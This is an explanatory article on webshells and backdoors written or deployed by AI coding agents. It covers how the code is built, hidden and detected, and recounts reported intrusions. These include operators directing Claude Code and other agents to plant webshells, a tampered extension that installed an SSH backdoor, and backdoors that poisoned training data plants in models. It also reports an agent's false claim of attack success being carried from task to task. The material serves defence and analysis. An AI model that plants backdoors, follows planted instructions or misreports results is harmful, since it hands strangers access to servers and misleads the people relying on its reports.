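# Webshell and backdoor code written by AI coding agents: how it arises and how it is detected

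## What webshells, backdoors and coding agents are

A webshell is a script on a web server that runs commands or code sent to it in web requests. Intruders install one after breaking into a server so that they can return and operate the machine from an ordinary browser. A webshell is one kind of backdoor, which is code that deliberately gives someone access that the system's owner did not approve.

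For most of the web's history, people wrote webshells by hand or copied them from one another, but coding agents can now write them too. A coding agent is a language model that writes files and runs commands in a loop, acting on the results. An agent may produce a webshell or other backdoor because its operator asked for one, because it followed an instruction that a stranger planted in a file, or because it learned a behaviour in training that its user doesn't know about. The code can look the same in all three cases, so a defender who finds it still has to work out how it got there.

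### One request, step by step

A web server holds scripts as well as fixed pages. When a request arrives for the address of a script, the server runs the script and sends the output back to the browser. A search page works this way: the script reads the search term out of the request, looks it up in a database and prints the matches. A webshell goes through the same motions except at the middle step. In outline:

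```
when a request arrives:
    value  = one named field of the request
    output = run value as a command
    reply with output
```

An intruder who wants to see which files a server holds sends a request to the webshell script's address, with a directory-listing command in the field that the script reads. The web server runs the script as it would any other. The script passes the text in that field to an execution sink, a function that runs its input as code or as a system command. The operating system carries out the command, and the script returns the listing in the reply. To run another command, the intruder changes the text in the field and sends the request again, without changing the script.

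A webshell receives commands as ordinary web traffic through the port that a public site has to leave open, so a firewall that blocks everything else still lets them in. The commands run with the rights of the web server's account. Those rights are often narrow, and an intruder who wants more has to find a second weakness on the machine. Between requests, a simple webshell is just a file on the disk, with no running process or open connection for anyone to notice.

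PHP is the most common language for webshells because so many sites run on it, but attackers can use any language the server can run, and webshells also exist in ASP.NET, Python, Perl and Ruby. Intruders use webshells to steal data, deface pages, upload more malware and pass commands to machines on the internal network that can't be reached directly from the internet. They range from a single line of code to full control panels, and many are disguised.

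### Exploits, reverse shells, bugs and backdoored models

An exploit gives an intruder access by using a flaw in a program to make the program do something it should not. The intruder may need it only once, to get the webshell onto the disk. A patch closes the flaw but does not delete the webshell.

With a reverse shell, the compromised machine connects to the intruder's computer and takes commands over that connection. This suits a machine that accepts no connections from outside, such as a laptop behind an office router. A reverse shell also leaves different traces from a webshell, because it needs a live process and an outgoing connection rather than a file and incoming requests.

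Bugs are harder to separate from webshells, because a bug can do what a webshell does. Suppose a programmer builds a page where network staff enter an address and the server tests whether that machine answers. The page puts the input into a system command without checking it, so a visitor can add a second command and the server will run that too. This flaw is called command injection. The vulnerable code matches the outline above, since it takes in a field, runs a command and returns the output. The difference is that the programmer meant to test connections, not to gain control as a webshell's author does.

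An owner who finds a bug fixes it and perhaps checks whether anyone has exploited it. If they find a backdoor, they have to assume that someone has accessed the machine, look for other backdoors, and change every password and key that the machine could reach.

A file's code may not reveal what its author intended, and it cannot show whether the server's owner approved it. Some hosting firms give customers web consoles that run commands, and companies hire testers to put webshells on company servers. A hidden password, a misleading file name or scrambled text is evidence of bad intent, sometimes strong, but a short, plain script may have none of these.

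Intent is harder to judge when an agent wrote the code, since it is unclear whether the model intended anything in the usual sense. For example, a short script with no login that runs whatever it receives in one field could come from three different sessions. In one, the operator asked for hidden access to someone else's server. In another, the user asked for a maintenance page and the model left out the login. In a third, the agent copied the script from a file that a stranger had planted in the project. The three scripts could be identical, and only the session records would distinguish them, which is a good reason to examine what an agent did as well as what it left on the disk.

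In machine learning, "backdoor" has a different meaning. A backdoored model has a hidden behaviour in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It works normally until a certain phrase or circumstance appears in its input, and then it does what the person who tampered with its training wanted. One way to create such a model is training-data poisoning, which means planting examples in the data it learns from. This kind of backdoor is in the model rather than in a script on a server, though the hidden behaviour may be to write backdoor code.

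### How a coding agent writes a file

The model in a coding agent only produces text, and a surrounding program, often called the harness, carries out actions. The harness sends the model the user's request, the project's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with prose or with a tool call, a structured message that names an action for the harness to perform. The harness may ask the user's permission before it performs the action. It then adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This loop usually ends when the model replies without a tool call, which may take a few turns for a small repair or hundreds for a long task.

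A tool call that writes a file has three parts that matter here. The labels vary between products, but the form is roughly this:

```
tool:     write_file
path:     public/status.php
content:  (the full text of the new file)
```

The tool name identifies the kind of action. The path often determines whether the content is dangerous. A webshell in a folder of test samples normally does nothing, but the same text in the folder the server publishes its pages from is live as soon as the harness saves it. A file scanner would examine the content, but a defender who can see the tool call can do so before the file exists.

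A tool call does not always hold a file's path and full content in separate fields. An editing tool may pass only the changed lines, so no single call contains the whole file. An agent can also create a file from the command line, which puts the path and content in one long string. If the agent downloads and runs a program that then writes a webshell, the webshell's text may not appear in any tool call.

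After an ordinary write, the content exists in up to four places:

- the file on the disk;
- the transcript, which is the stored record of the session with its prompts, replies, tool calls and results;
- the terminal, if the harness prints the new lines for the user to look over, though this copy usually goes when the window closes;
- version control, if someone commits the file. Git, the usual system, keeps the old text after a later commit deletes the file, and everyone who clones the full history gets a copy.

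Deleting the file therefore leaves the evidence mostly intact, which helps an investigator. But transcripts also record whatever else passed through the session, and they do not always stay on the user's machine. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, had transcripts stolen in 2026. An intruder obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a firm that trained and ran models for it, and used the key to copy agent transcripts from a storage bucket the companies shared. Most of the transcripts dated from 2025. A small number contained unredacted credentials, which the intruder used as a starting point to reach several of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. Cursor put the share of customers with exposed API credentials at less than 0.01%.

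### Four relations between an agent and malicious code

To say that an agent "wrote" a piece of malware can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

- **The agent composes the code.** The model produces the text in answer to a request. This includes the case where it reproduces a well-known webshell from its training, since nothing in the session supplied the text.
- **The agent copies it.** The text was in a file, a web page or a repository that the agent read, and the agent writes it to a new place where it can run.
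- **The agent quotes it for analysis.** A user asks what a suspicious file does, and the explanation repeats some of its lines.
- **The agent runs it unread.** The agent installs a package or starts a script whose text never passed through the model.

Copying code, quoting it and running it unread are all forms of relaying, that is, passing on code that came from elsewhere. The transcript usually shows whether the agent composed, copied, quoted or ran the code. Composed code appears first in the model's own output, while copied code appears first in the result of an earlier tool call, such as reading a file, and only afterwards in a call that writes. Quoting puts malicious text in the transcript but no live file on the machine, so a scanner that searches transcripts for such text will also flag defenders' legitimate work. When an agent runs code unread, the transcript may contain only an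 install command and a line reporting success, even though the machine now has a backdoor.

Quoting, copying and composing code can overlap. An agent that copies a script and rewrites half of it has composed part of it, and quoted webshell code becomes a live copy if the agent saves it as a script in a public web folder.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

One case from autumn 2026 involved a coding agent and a backdoor but fits these relations badly. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and programmers can add it to their editor as an extension. Cursor's editor fetches extensions from a marketplace that Cursor runs. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October 2026 reported that the marketplace had served a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension that day, between about 2:27 am and 1:35 pm Pacific time. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected.

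The copy came from the intruder who had taken the transcripts. The data stolen from Cursor's internal systems included a credential that let the intruder put files directly into the marketplace's cache, which stores the copies served to users. Rojas (2026) points out in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the tampered copies went out under the extension's genuine identifier, so checking the publisher's name would not have detected them.

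Early accounts got some details wrong. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reported that the package was on Open VSX, the open-source marketplace that Cursor's own marketplace draws on, but Cursor later stated that Open VSX never had the malware. The first notice listed only version 2.1.313, and the later update added 2.1.312.

Calum Hall, who heads the macOS security firm Phorion, reports in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026) that the intruder put a block of new code in front of what looked like the standard extension. The block ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, without any action by the user. It added the intruder's key to the list of keys that may log in over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, and tried to switch on the machine's SSH service. It then opened a tunnel to the intruder's server, through which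 the intruder could reach back into the machine, and installed startup entries to reopen the tunnel after a reboot. The code also sent the server the machine's name, the user's name and other details, which the intruder could use to decide which machines to enter first. According to Help Net Security, these details included the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys.

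Much of this did not work. Switching on SSH requires administrator rights, which an extension lacks on most Macs and Windows machines. On Macs, the script also treated an error message as a sign that remote login was already on, so it skipped the step that would have enabled it. Hall warned against relying on this mistake, because the backdoor was ready for use on a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the key or the startup entries.

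This code was a backdoor rather than a webshell, because it connected outward, as a reverse shell does, and no script waited on a web server for requests. It also did not exploit a flaw to escalate its privileges. Its intent is clearer than that of most files, since nobody adds a stranger's login key to an editor extension by accident. The bugs don't change that intent, and the code is still a backdoor even if they kept it from working.

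There is no known evidence that an agent composed the added code. Its bugs don't show who wrote it, since people and models both write faulty code. Claude Code did not copy or quote the code either, because the editor loaded the malicious block before the genuine extension started. On some machines, however, an agent may have run the code without reading it. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted by Help Net Security, observed that agents and automatic updates increasingly install such packages in place of people. An agent that installed this one for its user would have triggered the backdoor without seeing its code. Apart from that possibility, this was an ordinary supply-chain attack on a coding agent, and it should not be counted as malware written by AI.

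### How often webshells turn up

Firms that help organisations after a break-in publish regular figures on intrusions. One of them is Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco. Cisco Talos' *CTIR trends*, the index of its quarterly reports, records a spike in webshell use in the last quarter of 2024, when intruders increasingly deployed webshells against vulnerable web applications. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q2 2026* gives no figure for webshells' share of intrusions and omits them from its table of observed techniques, though Talos notes that the table is not exhaustive.

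The nearest substitute is the share of cases in which intruders exploited a public-facing application, a common way of getting a webshell onto a server. Cisco Talos's *IR trends Q3 2025* reports that this share rose from under 10% of Talos's cases in the second quarter of 2025 to over 60% in the third, largely because of ToolShell, an attack chain against Microsoft's SharePoint servers. By the first quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 18%, which Talos attributed to emergency patches and better detection, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, IntelFusions' *Ransomware share of Talos IR cases climbs to 27%* (2026) reports 33%, behind phishing at 37%, with most of the exploitation aimed at security gateways and other devices on the edge of a network.

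None of these figures measures webshell use, because many exploits never lead to a webshell, and an intruder with a stolen password can upload one without any exploit. A sixfold rise within one quarter was largely due to a wave of attacks on a single product. It is also often unclear how intruders got in. Cisco Talos found insufficient logging in 42% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and in several of them the gaps kept investigators from establishing how the intruder had entered or how much data had left. The figures also don't separate webshells written by a model from those written by a person.

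### Precision, recall and the base rate

Even a good figure for incidents would be a poor guide to how often a scanner encounters malicious files, because incident responders look at systems where something has already gone wrong, while a scanner checks every file, and nearly all files are harmless. The share of malicious items among all items examined is called the base rate, and claims about a detector mean little without it.

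Take an invented server with 10,000 scripts, of which 20 are webshells. The base rate is 0.2%. A detector goes through all of them, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Webshell | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless script | 72 | 9,908 | 9,980 |
| Total | 90 | 9,910 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 18 of 90, or 20%, so someone has to check five alarms on average to find one webshell. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low. Here it is about 0.33.

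Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here. The detector classifies 9,926 of the 10,000 scripts correctly, or 99.3%, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.8% correctly.

The dependence on the base rate can be written out. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless items that set off a false alarm, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

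In the example *f* is only about 0.7%, but it applies to 9,980 harmless scripts, so the roughly 70 false alarms far outnumber the 18 correct ones. On a test set of 1,000 webshells and 1,000 harmless scripts, the same detector would catch 900 webshells and raise about 7 false alarms. Its precision would be about 99% and its F1 about 0.94.

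## How a webshell is built and hidden

Scanners raise false alarms partly because every component of a webshell also has honest uses. A webshell needs an input channel, which is the part of the web request that carries the command, and an execution sink to run it. Many webshells put a decoding step between the two:

```
text   = a part of the request that the sender controls
text   = decode text                    (optional)
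result = run text as code or as a system command
```

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, found all three in a small file that it believed was part of China Chopper, a webshell that many intruder groups have used. The file took one named value from the request, decoded it from Base64 and passed it to a function that runs text as code. Base64 writes any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. It isn't encryption, because anyone can reverse it, but it prevents special characters from being altered in transit and keeps recognisable command words out of the traffic.

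Legitimate programs also read values from a request (contact forms), decode Base64 (mail programs) and run system commands (some backup pages). A webshell differs because it passes the sender's text to a function that executes it, so the sender decides what runs. *Research and application of artificial intelligence based webshell detection model* (Ma, Han and Zhou, 2024) reviews WSLD, a detection method that builds on this idea. WSLD reduces a webshell in any language to data transmission and data execution, and treats disguises as variations on those two parts.

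The way an attacker sends commands to a webshell affects whether the server logs them. A typical access log records the address of each request, including any parameters in it, but not the cookies or the body, which usually contains any form fields. If the commands are sent in cookies or the body, a defender may therefore see every visit to the webshell in the log without seeing the commands.

Webshells also differ in their sinks, the functions that execute the sender's text. *No Honor Among Thieves* (Starov, Dahse and colleagues, 2016) found that 59% of 481 distinct PHP webshells could run system commands and 43% could run arbitrary PHP code. A system command usually starts a new program, which monitoring software can detect, while PHP code can read files or query a database inside the server's existing process. A script can also execute the sender's text by saving it as a new script and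 then loading that script.

### Small shells and control panels

China Chopper splits the work between two machines. Rascagneres and Svajcer's *China Chopper still active 9 years later* explains that the script on the server does little more than the three lines above, while a client program on the intruder's computer contains all the logic for controlling the target. When the intruder clicks on a folder in the client, the program writes code to list that folder and sends that code to the script. Dark Reading's *Inside the Web Shell Used in the Microsoft Exchange Server Attacks* reports that the server part is short enough to type by hand and that the earliest known samples date from 2010. Its small size also meant that fewer antivirus products caught it at first.

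A defender who finds a China Chopper script learns almost nothing from it about what the intruder did, because the file browser and the database client were never on the server. Only recorded traffic or the effects on the machine can show which functions the intruder used.

A control panel keeps those functions in the script and displays them as a web page with buttons and forms. Starov and colleagues collected 1,449 files from hacking sites and from researchers' honeypots (decoy servers that attract intruders), then removed near-duplicates, broken files and other unsuitable scripts, leaving 481. Of these, 69% gathered information about the system, 67% could browse or change files, and about half had a database client. Fewer could guess passwords (19%), send bulk email (12%) or scan for open ports (10%).

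These figures describe the variety of PHP webshells in circulation around 2015, but they are weak evidence of which ones were on the most servers. The researchers counted near-identical scripts once, however often intruders installed them, and discarded files below a certain size, which probably removed some of the smallest shells. Family names are also imprecise because webshell authors borrowed code from one another. For example, part of c99, one of the best-known panels, appears in a family called Fx29.

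About a fifth of the 481 scripts contained packed code. Packing is a form of obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without changing what it does. It did not reliably help the scripts avoid detection. The researchers submitted the scripts to VirusTotal, which ran 56 antivirus engines on each file, and an average of 15 engines flagged each one. When they submitted unpacked versions, the average fell to 10. Some engines were presumably detecting the packing itself or matching signatures made from packed copies.

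Many panels also hid from visitors. Seventy-six checked the user agent, the text a browser or search engine sends to identify itself, and most of these returned a "page not found" error to Google's crawler. Another 11 showed that error to anyone without the right login. A site owner who sees the error in a browser may conclude that the file is gone when it is still on the disk.

Some webshells had backdoors of their own. Outsiders could bypass the login in 77 of the 250 scripts that had login code, and Starov and colleagues believed that the authors or redistributors had often done this on purpose. Other scripts revealed their location to outside servers when someone opened them, sometimes just by loading an image from elsewhere. The researchers ran webshells at unpublished addresses for eight weeks and recorded 690 attempts to reach them, from 71 network addresses. Anyone who reuses such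 a script, by hand or through an agent that copies it, may give strangers access too.

### Encrypted traffic, memory and images

HTTPS encrypts a webshell's traffic across the network, but the site's owner can read the requests once the server has decrypted them. Some webshells add their own encryption. The client encrypts each command before sending it, and the script decrypts it in the decoding step and encrypts the reply. Even after HTTPS decryption, the owner sees only unreadable text in a form field.

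*Detect and Prevent Web Shell Malware* (2020), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate, rates network signatures as unreliable for this reason, though they can find more copies of a known shell. The script must hold the encryption key or have some way to get it, so an investigator with both the file and the recorded traffic can often recover the commands.

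A memory-only webshell leaves no script on the disk. The NSA describes intruders who run their own web server program entirely in memory, sometimes on an ordinary workstation. That program has to listen for connections, so on a well-managed network it is easy to notice when the workstation starts answering on a new port.

Memory-only shells can also run inside the legitimate web server. Java application servers, for example, keep a list in memory of which code handles which address, and an intruder who can already run code there may be able to add an entry. This opens no new port, and searching the web folders won't reveal the shell. The owner has to inspect the running process, preferably before restarting it, because a restart erases both the webshell and the evidence. These cases only loosely fit the definition of a webshell as a script placed on a server, but the intruder still sends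 commands in web requests and code on the server still runs them.

A polyglot file is valid in two formats at once. Some image formats have room for extra text, which image viewers ignore. PHP's interpreter runs any code between PHP markers and outputs the rest of the file as is. A single file can therefore open as a photograph and also work as a webshell. Ma and colleagues include high-resolution images among the forms that webshells take.

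Code hidden in a polyglot image runs only when the interpreter processes the file, either because of the server's settings or because another script loads it as code. A site that checks only whether an upload opens as an image will accept a polyglot. Keeping uploads out of folders the server publishes, as the NSA advises, stops attackers from running the file by requesting it directly, but the owner still has to look for scripts that load files from the upload folder. A simpler method is to give a script a false extension. Starov and colleagues saw webshells download a file with an image extension, rename it as a Perl script and run it. Such a file need not be a real image, so opening it in an image viewer may be enough to expose it.

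### Cookie-controlled shells

A cookie is a small value that a website gives to a browser and the browser returns with later requests. In 2026 Microsoft described intruders who used cookies to control a group of PHP webshells on Linux servers. PHP gives scripts access to cookie values automatically, and defenders often examine these values less closely than addresses and form fields.

In the simplest variant, the malicious part of the script runs only if the request includes a cookie with the right value. It then executes whatever the sender supplies, and some versions also accept file uploads.

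In two other variants, the cookies also carry the instructions. The script splits the cookie values and turns the pieces into function names, file paths and decoding steps. If a second script is not already on the disk, the first builds it from encoded data, saves it and loads it. The more elaborate variant also checks the circumstances of the request before reading any cookie, and assembles the names of the PHP functions it needs at runtime.

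Such a file can look inert when inspected in several ways. Visitors' browsers and scanners that fetch the page don send the right cookie, so they get ordinary behaviour. The code of the elaborate variant contains layers of text handling and arithmetic but no readable name of an execution sink. The access log shows the intruder's request for the page, but usually not the cookie that distinguished it from an ordinary request. The second script may not exist until the intruder returns.

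The file's code looks suspicious, since few ordinary pages need to build function names one character at a time. But requesting the file produces little visible effect, so a defender can't establish that it is safe by requesting it and watching the result.

In one intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the intruder had access to the victim's hosting account and used the provider's control panel to add a cron job, a command that Linux runs at set times. The job rebuilt the webshell in a public folder whenever someone removed it, and set file permissions that made it harder to change or delete. The intruder did not need control of the whole server, and adding the job looked like routine account management. Microsoft does not say how many servers it found in this state, so the case does not show how common the method is.

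### Traces of placement

When a webshell is hard to recognize from its code, other evidence may expose it. The NSA's preferred method is to compare the live site with a known-good copy and examine every new or changed file. This works whatever language or disguise the webshell uses, as long as the webshell is in a file and the copy is in fact clean.

Location is the next thing to check. A script in a folder meant for uploaded pictures is suspicious because scripts don't belong there. Intruders also put webshells in folders where scripts do belong, and give them names that fit in. *Server Software Component* (2019), the webshell entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, includes a file called `spinstall0.aspx` that was placed in one of SharePoint's own folders in the ToolShell attacks. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, used the names `AuditReport.jspx` and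 `iisstart.aspx`, the second of which is close to the name of the default start page on Microsoft's web server. Some webshells have no file of their own. PHASEJAM, malware also listed in the catalogue, inserted webshells into legitimate files on network appliances.

File times help investigators decide what to examine first. A recent script among files from three years ago is worth checking. But intruders can alter the recorded times, and the NSA warns against assuming a change is genuine just because it appears to fall within a maintenance period.

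A file's owner can indicate how the file arrived. If staff publish a site from a deployment account, a script owned by the web server's account probably came through the web application, perhaps through an upload flaw. Ownership is weak evidence on sites that install their own updates, because the web server's account also owns many of their legitimate files.

Webshells also tend to have few visitors. One of NSA's sample log searches lists every URL for which the server answered requests from five or fewer user agents or five or fewer IP addresses. An intruder's requests may stand out because the intruder is unlikely to know, before breaking in, which browsers the site's usual visitors use. The requests may also lack a referer, the header that names the page a visitor came from, because no page links to the webshell. A legitimate page that few people visit can show all of these signs, and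 some applications create a new URL for every request, which fills the list with harmless results. NSA considers odd hours, distant locations and very large replies even weaker signs.

Internal servers need the same checks. Intruders often put webshells on systems that are not directly reachable from the internet, such as internal content management systems, where owners may be slower to install patches. When a webshell passes commands further into the network, other internal sites receive requests from a web server, which is unusual.

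Most of these traces come from a break-in, but a coding agent can put a webshell on a server without one. MITRE ATT&CK records an intruder who set Claude Code to plant a webshell on a Mexican government portal, and that intrusion would still leave such traces. An agent working in a developer's own project may not leave them. Its file can belong to the developer's account, have a plausible timestamp and reach the server with the next release. If the owner then makes the reference copy from that release, the copy will contain the webshell too, and the comparison will show no difference. The rare address, the agent's transcript and the project's version history may remain as evidence.

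### Legitimate look-alikes

A web file manager lets an administrator upload, edit and delete files from a browser, and some can also run commands. Malicious control panels have the same main functions, so one program could serve either an administrator or an intruder. For example, MITRE ATT&CK lists Vonloesch Jsp File Browser 1.2 among the webshells of FIN13, a group of intruders. Starov and colleagues left legitimate administration tools out of their collection, so their figures don't measure how well code alone distinguishes those tools from webshells.

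The evidence that separates an approved file manager from a webshell is mostly outside the file. Someone should be able to explain why an approved file manager is there, and it should have an installation record, a login tied to staff accounts, and visits from addresses that staff use. A match with the publisher's release does not prove that a file is approved, because an intruder can install an unmodified copy. The NSA notes that approved tools are also a risk, since a flaw in one can give an outsider the administrator's powers.

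A plugin updater downloads code, writes it into the site's folders and runs it. An agent or scanner that checks only for those actions could easily mistake it for a backdoor. The main difference is that a visitor's request may start the update but should not supply the code, which the updater fetches from a source its publisher chose. If the request can name any download address and the updater runs whatever it finds there, whoever sends the request controls what the server executes. The updater then works as a webshell, even if its author allowed this by mistake.

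A defender would judge an updater by checking where the download address comes from, who is allowed to start an update, and whether the program verifies the publisher's digital signature before running anything. A signature doesn't help if the publisher is malicious or an intruder has stolen the signing key. Code that regularly collects commands from a hostile server is a backdoor but not a webshell, like a reverse shell. Starov and colleagues left such scripts out of their count of features.

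Developers also leave debug pages behind. Some only print the server's settings, which helps an intruder but doesn't let them run code. Starov and colleagues discarded files that did only this. Other debug pages have a box where the developer types code for the server to run. Such a page has an input channel and an execution sink, so if it is on a public server without a login, a stranger can use it as a webshell.

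A page that works as a webshell may still be a bug rather than a backdoor. Version history can show whether the page was added during ordinary development work and whether anyone later tried to restrict it to test machines. A cron job that restores the page after deletion would suggest a backdoor. If an agent made the commit under a developer's name, the owner also needs the agent's transcript to determine which of them wrote the page.

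## Code an agent writes because an operator asked for it

Intruders ask coding agents for webshells to control other people's servers. Penetration testers may ask for the same code to attack a server whose owner has hired them to do so. A defender may want a few dozen webshells as samples for testing a scanner, and will never put them on a live site.

All of these requesters could type the same sentence, and a model that answered it would produce much the same script each time. Their situations differ in who owns the target, what the owner has agreed to and where the file will end up. The request includes those details only if the requester adds them, and an intruder can claim the same ones as a legitimate user.

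### What a model can tell from a request

The model also receives the earlier conversation and any project files the agent has opened, but the requester controls nearly all of this material. A document listing the machines a tester may attack could come from a client, or the requester could have forged it, and the model usually has no independent way to check. In frameworks that divide a job among many agents, each agent may receive only a small task that looks ordinary.

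A longer record helps, but it is not always enough. Cisco Talos collected prompt logs and other files that users of coding agents had left exposed, and published its findings in August 2026. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) covered them that month. One user had built a workspace around a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. The workspace listed which hosts were in and out of bounds, which kinds of flaw the programme excluded and what it paid for each level of severity. It also held more than 40 findings, each with its own evidence. Talos judged that the user appeared to be a legitimate researcher.

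Talos had 64 sessions from another user, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker, but the evidence was mixed on whether this person's work was legitimate. They worked against a test environment and had a report with a security company's name on it. They also acknowledged that a shared-hosting address did not belong to the target, and the logs later show password attacks on that address. If analysts can't tell from 64 finished sessions whether the work was legitimate, a model is unlikely to be able to tell from one message.

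### Webshells found beside an agent's logs

A transcript can show that an agent wrote a webshell. To prove that the agent also deployed it, an investigator needs a tool call that puts the file on the victim's server, and preferably evidence from the server that the file arrived. Several published cases prove neither that an agent wrote the webshell nor that it deployed it.

In June 2026 Hunt.io, a firm that tracks attackers' servers, found one whose files anyone could list and download. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes 2,431 files on it, including webshells in PHP and JSP (a Java format for web pages), some of them disguised as images. The same server held hundreds of output files from a coding agent. The operators had used Claude Code as the harness for DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model.

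Intruders installed one webshell on a Thai government system. They used SQL injection to get into the site's administration panel, then installed a polyglot file that was both a GIF image and a script. The script took its commands from the URL, so the site's access log may well have recorded them. The intruders were active in the panel as recently as 9 June, within the period covered by the agent's logs, 8 to 12 June.

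That overlap is suggestive, but Hunt.io attributes only reconnaissance, exploit development and phishing pages to the models, and never says that a model wrote or placed a webshell. Test entries in the Thai database suggest that someone was working by hand. The intruders could also have taken their webshells from a public collection. The case proves that webshells and an agent were on the same server, and that the operators used the agent for other parts of the intrusion. It provides very little evidence of whether Anthropic's models would have agreed to help, because the DeepSeek model did the reasoning inside Anthropic's harness.

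Ayush Panwar's 2026 report for the security firm CloudSEK describes a larger operation with a similar gap in the evidence. Its operator ran several coding agents without approval prompts and had an automated pipeline for breaking into WordPress sites and installing webshells. The pipeline's output file contained 12,048 records from 8,996 sites. Each record is for an administrator account that the operator had created, so the total is not a count of webshells. Panwar recovered agent transcripts but does not say that an agent wrote the webshells.

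Talos makes the same distinction explicitly in a case involving Deluge, a file-sharing program. The intruder had a list of 814 Deluge installations open to the internet, most of them with the default password, and logged in and uploaded a plugin. The plugin behaved much like a webshell. It read a command from one of Deluge's settings, ran it and wrote the output back to the same setting for the intruder to collect. The intruder used it to install cryptocurrency miners, and the wider operation, which also targeted a second file-sharing program, had as many as 582 miners connected at once.

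This intruder used AI for much other work, such as logging in to servers, repairing services and scheduling jobs. But Cisco Talos found nothing in the conversations that directly connected AI to the creation or deployment of the mining tools. The logs do not show an agent writing the plugin, though one may have done so in a session that nobody recovered.

### Agents told to generate and deploy webshells

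*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), a second Hunt.io investigation, comes closer to showing an agent at work on webshells. It describes SecFlow, a framework that split intrusions among specialist agents running on Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek models. The operator gave the agents GLUTTON, a dedicated tool for generating and controlling webshells. The agents' recovered assignments included generating server components with GLUTTON and trying to load webshells into the memory of victims' servers.

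Those assignments prove that the operator ordered agents to produce and deploy webshells. They are weaker evidence that a model wrote any webshell code, because GLUTTON came with ten ready-made templates, and an agent that fills in a template is mostly copying. The template puts only a small loader on the server. The client later sends the working code hidden in the pixels of an image, and that code runs in memory. A defender who finds the loader therefore has the same problem as with China Chopper.

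The deepest intrusion was into the office system of the Fengtai District government in China, where the intruders used about twenty server pages to run commands, copy databases, steal credentials and launch further malware. Hunt.io writes in one place that "the agent" uploaded a webshell to reach internal databases, but elsewhere it attributes the same kind of work to "the operator". The Fengtai files and SecFlow's session history came from different servers, although shared infrastructure and tools link the two. An agent probably deployed at least one of these webshells, but the published evidence doesn't include the tool call that would confirm it.

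SecFlow's records also show that an agent's own claim of success is poor evidence. An unsupported claim that one attack had worked passed from task to task as if it were a finding. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the framework kept assigning agents to use GLUTTON because of the original claim. A count of webshells based on those assignments would include some that almost certainly never ran.

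### The Mexican government breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator reportedly broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code. The Israeli startup Gambit Security documented the case from material on the operator's servers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands across 34 sessions, about five per prompt. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, citing Gambit's technical report of 10 April 2026, reports that Claude accounted for about 75% of the remote command execution and that the recovered material included more than 400 attack scripts.

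Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. But Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Anthropic's response supports the claim that someone misused Claude in this way, though it doesn't establish what each agency lost.

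The totals show that an agent ran thousands of commands for the operator, but they don't include a count of webshells. MITRE ATT&CK records that an intruder used Claude Code to plant a webshell on a Mexican government portal, which, if accurate, would be a case of deployment. The security company Trend Micro tracks a campaign under the name SHADOW-AETHER-040. According to a summary of its research on daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, the campaign targeted Mexican government bodies from late 2025, used Claude and deployed both webshells and an AI-generated Python backdoor called `implante_http`. The Japanese edition of Trend Micro's report also has a section on a "backdoor generated by AI". The target, period and model match the breach that Gambit documented, so this may be the same operation under another name.

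Of these cases, `implante_http` is the best evidence that a model wrote backdoor code because an operator asked for it. A model did not necessarily write the webshells too. Both campaigns that Trend Micro studied, the second of which targeted Brazilian financial organisations, used Neo-reGeorg, a ready-made tool that passes traffic through a script on a web server.

Trend Micro found that the agents generated many of their tools and scripts during the intrusion, which made products that rely on known signatures less likely to catch them. But a scanner could recognise an unmodified copy of Neo-reGeorg, so known signatures may still help detect an intrusion that uses newly written tools.

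### How often models refuse

One of the novice bounty hunters in the Talos logs asked an agent to plant a backdoor on a target. Talos does not say whether the agent did it. Recovered logs, even extensive ones, are a poor basis for estimating how often models agree to such requests.

The largest set of agent sessions with a count of refusals comes from OALABS, a malware research group. An intruder ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner saved the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the files held more than 1,000 agent sessions and documented the breach of at least 14 companies. The logs of those sessions recorded nine policy violations for Claude (Opus 4.5) and one for Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex).

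Ten blocks in over 1,000 sessions is less than one per hundred, but this doesn't measure how often the model refused to write malicious code. A session can contain many requests, including harmless ones. The intruder had copied his Claude installation from a software developer, along with the developer's sessions, and some of those old sessions may be in the total. A model can also decline in an ordinary reply, which might not count as a policy violation.

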